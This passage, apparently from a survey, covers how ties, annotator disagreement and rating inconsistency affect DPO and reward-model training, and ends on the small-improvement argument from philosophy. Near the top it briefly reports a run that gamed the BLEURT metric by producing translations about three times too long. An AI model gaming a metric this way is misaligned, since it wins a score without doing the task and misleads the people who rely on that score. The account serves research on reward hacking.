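The first experiment added the tied pairs to ordinary DPO. DPO needs a winner in each pair, so the translation with the very slightly higher score counted as the winner. The next table gives each method's best BLEURT score in Chinese–English translation and how far the model had moved from its starting point (its KL divergence). It leaves out one run that exploited BLEURT by producing translations about three times too long.

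| Training | Best score | Distance from start |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.6 | 0 |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 |
| DPO, ties added as wins | 66.6 | 18.2 |
| Rao–Kupper version, ties added | 67.1 | 11.7 |
| Davidson version, ties added | 67.1 | 13.3 |

Adding ties as wins reduced the gain of 5.5 points by half a point. The tie-aware versions kept the full gain and moved less than half as far from the starting model as DPO trained on clear pairs. Staying closer is useful because a model that moves far is more likely to exploit flaws in the score, as the excluded run did. In French–English translation, adding ties as wins caused hardly any loss, since all four methods peaked between 76.4 and 76.6.

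The summarization results are less clear. Another reward model scored the new summaries against 256 written by people. The best win rates were 71.5% for DPO trained on clear pairs, 69.5% for DPO with ties added as wins, 68.0% for the Rao–Kupper version and 71.5% for the Davidson version. With only 256 summaries, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The Rao–Kupper version reached its best result much closer to the starting model, though.

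Chen, Yang and colleagues also checked whether their tied summaries were close in quality. They reversed the human verdict on every tied pair and trained again with ordinary DPO. The win rate was 60.9%, compared with 58.6% with the original verdicts, so people's choices in those pairs seem to have made little difference.

The benefit of training on ties was clearest in the margins on new translations. After training on clear pairs only, the margins on tied pairs averaged close to zero, but their standard deviation was 13.2, larger than the average lead of 8.2 on clear pairs. In the Rao–Kupper version, the standard deviation on tied pairs was 1.3 and the average lead on clear pairs was 2.9. A model trained without ties therefore often strongly favours one of two near-equal answers for no good reason.

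### Separating the ties from the new loss

A tie-aware loss also changes how the model learns from wins. In the Rao–Kupper version, an answer has to beat the other by more than a tie threshold to win, so each win pushes the model harder to separate the two answers. Comparing this version with ordinary DPO therefore mixes the effect of the ties with the effect of the threshold. Chen, Yang and colleagues could have separated the two effects by training their new versions on clear pairs alone, but they didn't.

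Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, did make this comparison, using a loss also based on Rao and Kupper's model. They trained Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 20,000 pairs at a time. Some pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4, and pairs with identical scores counted as ties. Others came from Chatbot Arena, where the ties were votes cast by people. The table shows how often each trained model favoured the right answer on 1,500 held-out pairs.

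| Method | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Arena, no ties | Arena, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 76.4% | 75.0% | 77.5% | 76.3% |
| Tie-aware DPO | 77.2% | 76.4% | 76.8% | 78.5% |

Ordinary DPO, which had to treat each tie as a win for one response, got worse on both datasets. The tie-aware method got slightly worse with GPT-4's ties and better with the human ties from Arena votes. That improvement is more impressive because the training sets were all the same size, so the ties replaced pairs that had a winner.

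Still, the improvement is encouraging but weak evidence that human ties help, because it amounts to 25 of the 1,500 pairs and depends on the tie threshold. The table uses a threshold of 0.1, which implies that equally good answers tie only 5% of the time. Human ties raised accuracy by only 0.3 points with a threshold of 0.5, which Guo and colleagues used in most of their other experiments, and lowered it by 0.9 points with a threshold of 0.8. They also don't explain what they did with "both bad" votes, which are nearly as common on Arena as ties.

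*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) argues that leaving out a tie option distorts reward scores. The argument assumes that annotators follow the Rao–Kupper model, and that those who would have reported a tie pick a winner at random when they have to choose. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices then underestimates the margin between two answers' scores. If equally good answers would tie half the time, a true margin of 1 is estimated as 0.77 and a true margin of 3 as 2.54.

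The mathematics is right, but the effect depends entirely on annotators settling ties by coin flip. In Rao and Kupper's account, an annotator forced to choose could pick whichever answer seems even slightly better, and the Bradley–Terry model would then recover the true margin. The kidney survey is also evidence against pure coin-flipping, since people who asked for a flip mostly seemed to lean towards the patient the majority preferred.

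Liu, Ge and Zhu ran their main experiment with ties on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public dataset of more than 160,000 pairs. They had two language models judge whether the answers in each pair were "equally good". Llama 3 labeled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2 labeled 3,553. The researchers then trained a tie-aware model and an ordinary DPO model on sets with different shares of ties. As the share rose, the tie-aware model won more of the comparisons between the two, and it did well when every training pair was a tie.

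That last result suggests that ordinary DPO made its model worse by training it on the recorded winners of the tied pairs. It doesn't show that the tie-aware model learned anything from the ties. All margins in DPO start at zero, where a tie produces no gradient, so a tie-aware model trained only on ties should stay at its starting point.

None of these three papers compares its loss with the 2017 rule that counts a tie as half a win for each answer. That soft label also pulls the margin to zero, and it needs no extra parameter. The experiments therefore give good reason not to record ties as wins for one answer, but they don't show that developers need a special model of ties.

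### Ties when wins are scarce

Ties can matter much more when few comparisons have a winner. In *Multi-Type Preference Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots from comparisons of short stretches of behaviour. A program stood in for the human judge and reported a tie whenever the true rewards of the two stretches differed by less than a threshold. For each tie, the researchers added the squared difference between the two predicted scores to the loss. The gradient of this term with respect to the difference grows in proportion to the difference, whereas the gradient of the Rao–Kupper loss for a tie never exceeds 1 in magnitude.

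They added the new term to four existing methods and tested each on ten tasks, with 200 to 1,000 comparisons per task. The average reward rose in all 40 combinations, though results often varied widely between the five runs of each. The average gain over eight of the tasks was 27%.

That figure excludes two tasks in which the methods got almost no reward without learning from ties, so the percentage gains ran into the thousands. In one of them, a small ball had to reach a target, and fewer than 5% of comparisons had a winner. Learning from ties raised one method's average reward on this task from about 1 to 677, compared with 897 for a system trained directly on the true reward.

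Ties were useful here because two failed attempts are worth the same, and a model trained on very few pairs with a winner can learn a lot from that. Chatbot developers rarely have so few of these pairs, since most Arena voters pick a winner.

### Reward models that can give equal scores

A reward model's own scores can also tie. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a distributional reward model that predicts a probability for each whole-number score from 1 to 9. Suppose it gives each of two answers a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7. If the scores are independent, each answer beats the other 24% of the time, and they tie 52% of the time.

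The training loss uses pairs with a winner and raises the probability that the winner's score is strictly higher, so it penalizes any probability of equal scores. A developer with tied labels could train the model to raise the probability of equal scores on the tied pairs.

The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2 on four benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o, the best earlier model in the comparison. Switching the same model to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss lowered results by 1.1–2.1%. These results support predicting a spread of scores, but they don't show whether training on ties helps.

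In another test, the researchers used the most likely score from each spread instead of the average. Performance fell by 8.7–17.5%, mainly because too many answers tied, and ties can only lower performance on a benchmark where every question has one winner.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) includes a "Ties" set that tests whether reward models give similar scores to equally good answers. For example, a model might score Mars, Venus, Saturn and the Moon as answers to "Name a planet in the solar system". It must score all three planets above the Moon, and the gap between the lowest-scored planet and the Moon must exceed the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored planets. A model that gives Mars 4, Venus 3, Saturn 1 and the Moon 0 meets the first condition but fails the second, because Saturn is only 1 point above the Moon but 3 points below Mars. Training a chatbot on those scores would push it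 more strongly towards always answering "Mars" than towards preferring Saturn to the Moon.

Skywork's results on this set showed that a reward model can learn to give correct answers fairly similar scores without training on tied labels. The tie-aware methods from 2024 predate this test, so their original experiments can't show whether tied labels would help further.

*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes the ties subset, reducing the benchmark from 1,865 cases to 1,763, because its evaluation method needs one right answer and three wrong ones. Ties can thus be missing from reward model testing as well as training.

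### When a tie expresses a conflict

A program that calculates a true reward, or a metric such as BLEURT, scores both options on a single scale and treats them as tied when their scores are close. These ties therefore never reflect difficulty in weighing one option's strengths against the other's.

In UltraFeedback, GPT-4's overall score combines several criteria, including helpfulness and truthfulness, so two tied answers can have very different scores on each. A tie still means indifference, because fixed weights determine how much truthfulness makes up for a loss of helpfulness, and raising either answer's score on any criterion would break the tie.

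Only the Arena votes could include ties from people who were torn, and the data don't identify those ties. The experiments therefore can't show what happens when a developer trains on them, though the losses themselves give some idea.

When two answers are nearly equal, pulling their margin to zero changes little, because the margin was already small. A conflicted pair can have a large margin. Suppose a reward model scores answers by adding up accuracy and kindness, each with a weight of 1, and a torn annotator presses "tie" on two pairs:

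| Pair | Blunt answer's lead in accuracy | Blunt answer's lead in kindness | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | −3 | −1 |

If accuracy gets two-thirds of the weight that kindness gets, the first pair has a margin of zero, but the kind answer scores higher in the second. Both margins are zero only if accuracy and kindness both get zero weight. Pairs with a winner will prevent that, but the two ties still push both weights down. With the Rao–Kupper settings used above, they push each weight down about 100 times as hard as a tie between two near-copies that differ by 0.1 in that quality.

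The annotator may have been torn because both qualities mattered. Training on the ties reduces the weight the reward model gives to both, so it could make more mistakes on pairs where one answer is simply more accurate. A real reward model is far more flexible than this sum and might learn to treat feedback on fiction as a special case if it is trained on enough similar pairs.

Dropping the conflicted pairs isn't clearly better. Other pairs would then determine the conflicted pairs' margins, and the translation experiment suggests that this could produce a strong, arbitrary preference. With a margin of zero, the chatbot at least keeps the balance between bluntness and kindness it started with, although nobody chose that balance either.

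To test which effect is larger, developers could ask annotators why they pressed "tie", then train one reward model with the ties from torn annotators and another without them. They could compare the two models on pairs where the answers differ only in accuracy or only in kindness. If ties from torn annotators do weaken the reward for both qualities, the model trained on them should make more mistakes.

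## Disagreement between annotators and inconsistency within one

A pair can end up without a clear winner even when nobody presses "tie". Suppose ten annotators split five to five between the blunt and the kind answer to the short-story writer. They may have firm and opposite preferences. They may have read the task differently, with half asking which answer would improve the story and half asking which would keep a beginner writing. Or they may be individually inconsistent, so that many of them would vote the other way if asked again tomorrow.

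Nobody in these cases has reported a tie, and the split doesn't show that any one annotator finds the answers incomparable.

If annotators disagree because they have stable, opposing preferences, the developer has to decide whose preferences the chatbot should follow, or let each user choose. If they disagree because they interpret the instructions differently, the instructions need to be clearer. Votes that change when the same annotator judges the same pair again are weak evidence of what anyone wants.

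### Diverging preferences in two datasets

*Diverging Preferences* uses the individual votes behind two datasets whose creators had previously published only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four people, who could report a tie or mark either answer as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people rated each answer separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. (The direct comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference* came later.) *Diverging Preferences* counts a one-point difference between a person's two ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

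Annotators had diverging preferences on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, meaning they preferred opposite answers and at least one preference was more than slight. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

These rates alone don't show that people have different tastes. If one answer in every pair were plainly better and each of four annotators independently picked the wrong one 10% of the time, they would still disagree on 34% of pairs. The researchers therefore read samples of the diverging pairs to see how the answers differed. They identified ten causes of disagreement, and a pair could have more than one.

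| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
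| Errors | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. The prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program) was underspecified. One answer described such a server, and the other displayed a command prompt. Two annotators with the same tastes can disagree about these answers if they have different ideas of what the user wanted.

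The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. Three of the researchers labelled the same new pairs and agreed moderately well, scoring nearly 0.6 out of 1 after allowing for chance.

The listed causes of disagreement were inferred from the answers, without asking the annotators. Annotators who don't care about length can split over two answers even when one is much longer. The list also couldn't include inconsistency within one annotator, because nobody judged the same pair twice.

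### Reward models on divided pairs

An even split between annotators gives a Bradley–Terry margin of zero, so a reward model could represent disagreement with small margins. To do this for a new pair, it would have to predict the disagreement from the text. The researchers tested this with models based on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They trained some on each pair's majority label, which is the usual practice, and others on every vote.

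The reward models scored two answers about as far apart when annotators disagreed about them as when they agreed. For example, a model trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings scored the answers 1.57 points apart on average when no annotator opposed the majority's choice, and 1.34 points apart when each answer had an annotator who significantly preferred it. The gap was 0.86 points on pairs that most annotators considered a tie.

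Small margins also did not identify the pairs where annotators had significant preferences on both sides. Detection was measured by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random divided pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair. Guessing scores 0.5. The Bradley–Terry model scored 0.458 on MultiPref when trained on majority labels and 0.438 when trained on every vote, so its margins were, if anything, slightly larger on divided pairs. A chatbot trained on this model's rewards would learn to side with one group of annotators as firmly as it learned to avoid answers that nobody liked.

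AI judges, which developers use to evaluate chatbots, had a similar problem. On MultiPref, one judge picked a winner on 73.8% of diverging pairs, 73.1% of pairs where people agreed on the winner and 42.6% of pairs that most people called a tie. The pattern was weaker on HelpSteer2, where the figures were 57.3%, 64.6% and 51.9%.

When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should have complied with a request or refused it, the AI judge preferred the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. The researchers also examined six ambiguous prompts from WildBench, a public benchmark, for which one chatbot had asked the user for clarification. That chatbot lost on five of the six.

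The researchers suggest removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. The benchmarks would then stop penalizing a chatbot for a defensible policy, but they would not measure how chatbots handle questions that divide people.

### A mean and a variance for each answer

To represent disagreement directly, the researchers built a distributional reward model that predicts a mean score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer. A large $\sigma$ means that people would probably score the answer very differently. The difference between two answers' scores then follows a bell curve with

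$$\text{mean} = \mu_A - \mu_B \qquad \text{variance} = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

The model converts this curve into predicted votes. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, a difference of up to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training brings each label's predicted share of the votes closer to its share of the annotators' votes.

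The table shows the predicted votes for two pairs. In both, the answers have equal means and $\rho$ is zero.

| $\sigma$ of each answer | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 12% | 76% | 12% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 13% | 14% | 13% | 30% |

A Bradley–Terry model would give both pairs a margin of zero. The mean-and-variance model can distinguish them, and could also distinguish a pair that ten people call a tie from one that splits them into two strongly opposed groups.

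The correlation $\rho$ represents how alike the two answers are. In training, it equals the share of annotators who reported a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. A tie therefore counts as a sign of similarity, even if the annotator was torn between two very different answers.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) had already proposed a mean-and-variance model. That model treats the two scores as independent and learns only from which answer won, so it ignores ties and the strength of each preference. The next table compares the methods. Accuracy is how often a model gives the higher score to the answer an annotator chose.

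| Method | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues' model | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-variance model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted shares of the ratings 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new model is better than Bradley–Terry at detecting pairs that divide annotators, and it is no less accurate. Using ties and preference strengths probably helped, although the researchers changed several things at once.

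But 0.615 is a modest score, and a developer who used the model to set divided pairs aside would miss many of them and remove many agreed ones. The estimate is also uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction, because the 500 test pairs from MultiPref should include only about 55 significantly divided ones. Part of the gap arises because Bradley–Terry's margins tended to be slightly larger on divided pairs, not smaller. Flagging its largest margins instead of its smallest would have scored 0.542.

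### Several causes behind one variance

A large variance shows that people's scores for an answer would probably differ, but not why. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but isn't in the reward model's input. It includes who the annotator is, which criterion they applied and any random error in their judgment. Their model combines all of these in one distribution.

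They tested it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. For half of the comparisons, annotators had chosen the more helpful answer, and for the other half they had chosen the less harmful one. The reward model didn't know which instruction applied. To measure the effect, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores the text could explain:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means } \mu}{\text{variance of the means } \mu + \text{average of } \sigma^2}$$

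The share of variation explained was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons, and 0.53 for one trained on both. Mixing the two instructions left nearly half of the variation unexplained.

In this experiment the researchers knew the cause because they had combined the data themselves. A developer who saw the same fall in a new dataset couldn't tell whether annotators had read the instructions differently, had opposite tastes or had become careless.

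Knowing that an answer is divisive can be useful even when the cause is unknown. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts. A model that predicted a distribution of scores for each answer, and judged the answer by the bottom 1% of that distribution, preferred the harmful answer for 13%. It was slightly less accurate on helpfulness, at 66.2% compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

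Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if a developer ignores hidden context and annotators compare all pairs of answers equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks the answers by their average share of votes against the alternatives, known in voting theory as the Borda count. This ranking can favour a majority with a mild preference over a minority with much more at stake. Suppose a chatbot advises students on paying for university, and 80% of them find information about grants for low-income families a slight nuisance, worth −1 to each. The other 20% need it, and it is worth 20 to each. The average value is 3.2, but the information loses the vote by 80 to 20. They prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone.

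The annotators' other votes contain part of the missing information. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that distributional models average over annotators separately for each answer, so they can't use the fact that the same person made many comparisons. If the five people who preferred the blunt feedback on one story also prefer it on twenty others, they probably have a stable taste. Developers can look for such patterns if they record which annotator cast each vote.

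### Distributional models in 2026

Votes for a winner also don't determine how large the variances are. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all predicted wins unchanged. The model in *Diverging Preferences* avoids this problem because its cutoffs for ties and slight preferences are fixed. Doubling all the scores would turn some predicted ties into preferences, so the tie and slight-preference labels, which developers often discard, help to set the scale.

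Fang and colleagues instead add two labels for each answer, which record whether its quality passes a low bar $\tau_1$ and a high bar $\tau_2$. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to the chances of passing each bar. Then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2} \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. If 84% of people think an answer passes the low bar and 50% think it passes the high one, $z_1$ is 1 and $z_2$ is 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 1. If the shares are 60% and 40%, opinion is more spread out, with a standard deviation of about 2.

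This would measure disagreement about each answer if the labels came from many people, but Fang and colleagues took theirs from other reward models and AI judges. These sources gave one verdict per answer, so the labels contained no direct information about how people differ. Training on MultiPref with labels from a Skywork reward model raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 71.7% for Bradley–Terry to 82.1%. Much of that gain may come from the Skywork model's existing ability to judge answers.

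A bell curve also has only one peak. If half of the annotators rate an answer 1 and half rate it 5, the curve will centre on 3, a rating that nobody gave. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) therefore built a model that can predict several peaks. It starts from a random number and removes the noise in steps, using the prompt and the answer, to produce a score. Repeating this 32 times gives a spread of scores that can take any shape.

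They compared these spreads with individual HelpSteer2 ratings. The model predicted separate peaks for 37.6% of answers whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% of those with a wider range, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. The predictions therefore track human disagreement only loosely. Ratings differed by at most one point on about 57% of the answers, so nearly half of the predictions with separate peaks were for answers on which annotators roughly agreed.

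*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) finds a similar weakness in other models. Their predicted variances rise with the actual variances but cluster near the middle of the range, so the models don't separate moderate from high disagreement well.

With only three to five ratings per answer, one person's uncharacteristic rating can produce a second peak, which may look like a separate group of annotators who disagree with the rest. Finding out whether that person would give the same rating again requires asking them twice.

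### Non-attitudes and other unstable answers

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the labels used in RLHF may not express a preference at all. They build on survey research from the 1960s by the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared people's answers to the same political questions months apart and found that many seemed almost random. The people who gave those answers apparently had no settled opinion but answered anyway. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

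Ghafouri and colleagues found similar cases in PRISM, where participants rated chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. One participant wrote "Hello" on three occasions, got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

They divide annotators' responses into four types, each with its own remedy.

| Type | What lies behind the response | Example of repeated ratings | Suggested treatment |
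|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but answers anyway | A greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or reduce its weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question |
| Measurement artifact | The person misread the answer or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
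| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

To see how common each type was, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for participants who had rated the same model's identical answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 cases and classified 25 of them (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine preference. The 57% is a share of these inconsistent cases, not of all ratings.

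The classification also depends heavily on Ghafouri and colleagues' view of which topics people can have preferences about. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges counted as non-attitudes, while none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks did. They acknowledge that they can't observe what participants were thinking. PRISM participants rated answers within conversations, and a cheerful greeting may be more welcome in one conversation than in another.

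These are also ratings, not comparisons, and inconsistent ratings don't necessarily mean inconsistent preferences between answers. Someone who is generous one day and strict the next may give the same answer 87 and then 54, but prefer it to another answer both times.

People can also respond differently when only the wording changes. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of these prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. However, the average ratings of those two prompts were 15 points apart, so many annotators may have seen a real difference between them.

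### Filtering inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, then divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. They counted annotators with a high ratio as inconsistent and did not use repeated labels.

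Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so an annotator whose scores vary within a theme isn't necessarily inconsistent. Someone who gives every prompt about animal cruelty a 100 will look consistent, while someone who gives mild cases 40 and severe ones 100 may look inconsistent, even though they have a clear view and would give the same scores next week.

The filter also tends to keep stricter annotators. Those with below-median ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency makes labels more lenient. It could equally mean that lenient people make finer distinctions, in which case filtering them out would remove a genuine point of view.

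The size of the effect is uncertain too. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, using only the more consistent half changed 17 majority labels, and using only the less consistent half changed 11. These 28 changes would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts, so the headline figure may combine changes from two opposite filters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

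### Whether richer noise models are enough

One reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that richer noise models can already handle unstable answers, for example by estimating a separate error rate for each annotator and a separate difficulty for each pair.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every pair has one true label, either a win for one of the answers or a tie. Its model estimates how often each annotator reports each label when a given label is true. The procedure estimates the true labels, uses them to estimate the annotators' reliability, revises the labels using those reliability estimates, and repeats until the results settle. A version of DPO then trains on the estimated winners, dropping pairs whose estimated label is a tie and giving less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree.

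This method infers reliability from how well an annotator's labels fit everyone else's. Suppose seven of ten annotators always prefer kind feedback and three always prefer blunt feedback. The model will probably rate the three as unreliable, even if they would give the same labels again. Huang and colleagues describe the true label as a statistical summary, not the one correct answer, but the minority's votes still lose influence.

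Ghafouri and colleagues reply that their four types need different treatments, and that a single noise model would not distinguish a response with no information about values from one that depends on the wording of the question. They add that the inconsistency they found leans towards lenient harm ratings, whereas standard noise models assume that errors cancel out.

The point about leniency is weaker because it rests on the theme measure, and a model like Huang and colleagues' can represent annotators who lean towards one label. The need for different treatments is a better argument, but mainly for collecting different data. No noise model can distinguish a firm minority view from a random vote on a pair that each person labelled only once. If people labelled the same pair more than once, a noise model could estimate each person's inconsistency separately, and developers could use it alongside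 the four types.

### What a second vote from the same person adds

Suppose many people vote on one pair. Let $p$ be the chance that a particular person picks answer A on a given occasion, and let $\bar{p}$ be the average of $p$ over everyone. The variance of a single vote has two parts:

$$\bar{p}(1 - \bar{p}) = \text{variance of } p \text{ between people} + \text{average of } p(1-p)$$

The first term on the right is disagreement between people, and the second is inconsistency within them. With one vote per person, we can estimate only the total. If people vote twice on the same pair and the votes are independent, a person's two votes differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. Half the share of people whose votes differ therefore estimates the inconsistency, and subtracting it from the total estimates the disagreement.

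When annotators split evenly on a pair, the total variance of their labels, coded 0 or 1, is 0.25. If 10% of them reverse their choice when they label the pair again, inconsistency accounts for 0.05, or a fifth of the total, and disagreement between people accounts for the rest. If 50% reverse, inconsistency accounts for all of it.

The next table applies this to the ten annotators who split five to five over the blunt and the kind answer.

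| Reason for the split | Expected reversals in a second vote |
|---|---|
| Firm opposite preferences | Almost none |
| Different readings of the task, which each person keeps | Almost none |
| Everyone votes at random | About half |
| Everyone is torn but follows a personal rule, such as picking the shorter answer | Almost none |

Repeated votes from the same annotator can separate stable disagreement from inconsistent answers, but they can't separate opposite tastes from different readings of the task. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass a consistency test, and so will someone who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". To find out whether the readings matter, a developer could ask a more precise question, such as which answer would improve the story more. If the votes then converge, the annotators probably disagreed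 because they read the original question differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat so that people are less likely to remember their first answer. In their example, 500 repeats add only $250 to a $5,000 project.

They suggest at least 15–20 repeats per person, which is enough to estimate each annotator's consistency but not to explain the split on a particular pair. Explaining a split requires many people to judge the same pair twice. Even if each of the ten annotators voted the same way both times, the true reversal rate could be as high as about 26%. Developers would probably reserve this testing for a sample of important or heavily divided pairs.

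A high reversal rate on such a pair would show that the votes aren't firm, but not whether the annotators are indifferent or torn. To find that out, a developer would have to change one of the answers and ask again.

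## The small-improvement test

In the small-improvement argument, philosophers slightly improve one of two options and ask whether it is then better than the other. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) traces the argument to a remark by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954. Ronald de Sousa stated it in 1974, Joseph Raz used it in 1986 to defend incomparability, and Chang later used it to defend parity.

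### The argument applied to two answers

Suppose an annotator presses "tie" on the blunt answer (A) and the kind answer (B) to the short-story writer. The blunt answer contains a small mistake: it calls the narrator's sister a cousin. Correcting that word gives a new answer, A-plus. The argument has four premises:

1. The annotator prefers neither A nor B.
2. The annotator prefers A-plus to A.
3. The annotator doesn't prefer A-plus to B.
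4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.

It follows that A and B were not equally good. As neither was better, "better", "worse" and "equal" all fail to describe them.

Raz's example was a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Flanigan and Halstead (2018), in *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism, and Incomparability*, compare St Paul's Cathedral with the Eiffel Tower. Neither seems more impressive, and a tiny improvement to St Paul's wouldn't change that. Raz concluded that such options are incomparable, and Boot agrees, while Chang concluded that they are on a par. The dispute matters little for a reward model, because equal scores would be wrong in either case.

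### Why one correction is not enough

The fourth premise fails for an annotator who can't notice small differences. Suppose the tie threshold is 1 and the annotator's scores are −0.7 for A, 0.6 for A-plus and 0 for B.

| Comparison | Score difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A-plus against A | 1.3 | A-plus preferred |
| B against A | 0.7 | Tie |
| A-plus against B | 0.6 | Tie |

This annotator gives the verdicts that the argument requires but isn't torn between A and B. B is slightly better than A, and A-plus is slightly better than B, but both differences are too small to notice. It follows that A and B aren't equally good, but not that they are incomparable.

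*Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) developed a theory of such preferences. It dropped economists' usual assumption that someone who is indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, is also indifferent between x and z, and showed that the result is essentially a scale with just-noticeable differences. The three essay drafts are an example, since only the first and third are noticeably different. Rao and Kupper's tie threshold adds random error to the same idea.

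False alarms of this kind could be common. Suppose A ties with B, and A's score is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 below B's to 1 above it. A correction that adds 1.3 to A's score leaves it within 1 of B's, and so still tied, whenever A starts at least 0.3 below B, which happens 35% of the time.

### What the argument assumes

Van Hees and colleagues identify the assumption behind the argument, which is that anyone who prefers x to y and is indifferent between y and z must also prefer x to z. The threshold annotator violates this assumption if we read the ties as indifference. Without the assumption, the three verdicts always fit a complete ranking with no cycles of strict preference, so they don't establish incomparability by themselves.

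In 1976 the economist Kotaro Suzumura introduced a different condition, which gives a weaker conclusion. It requires that if a chain of "at least as good as" judgments leads from x to y, then y isn't strictly better than x. Reading both ties as indifference would violate this condition, because A would be at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A-plus, even though A-plus is better than A. So at least one of the ties must be a case of incomparability, but the verdicts aren't enough to tell which.

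Someone who prefers A-plus to A but is indifferent between each of them and B can lose money through a series of trades. Starting with A-plus, they would trade it for B, then trade B for A, and finally pay a little to get A-plus back. Preferences that meet Suzumura's condition contain no such cycle, even if they are incomplete. On this analysis, the small-improvement verdicts may therefore be a problem for rational choice only when the person's ranking is complete.

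These results cover a single set of three options. A developer who asks about more versions of the answers can rule out more.

### A chain of three answers

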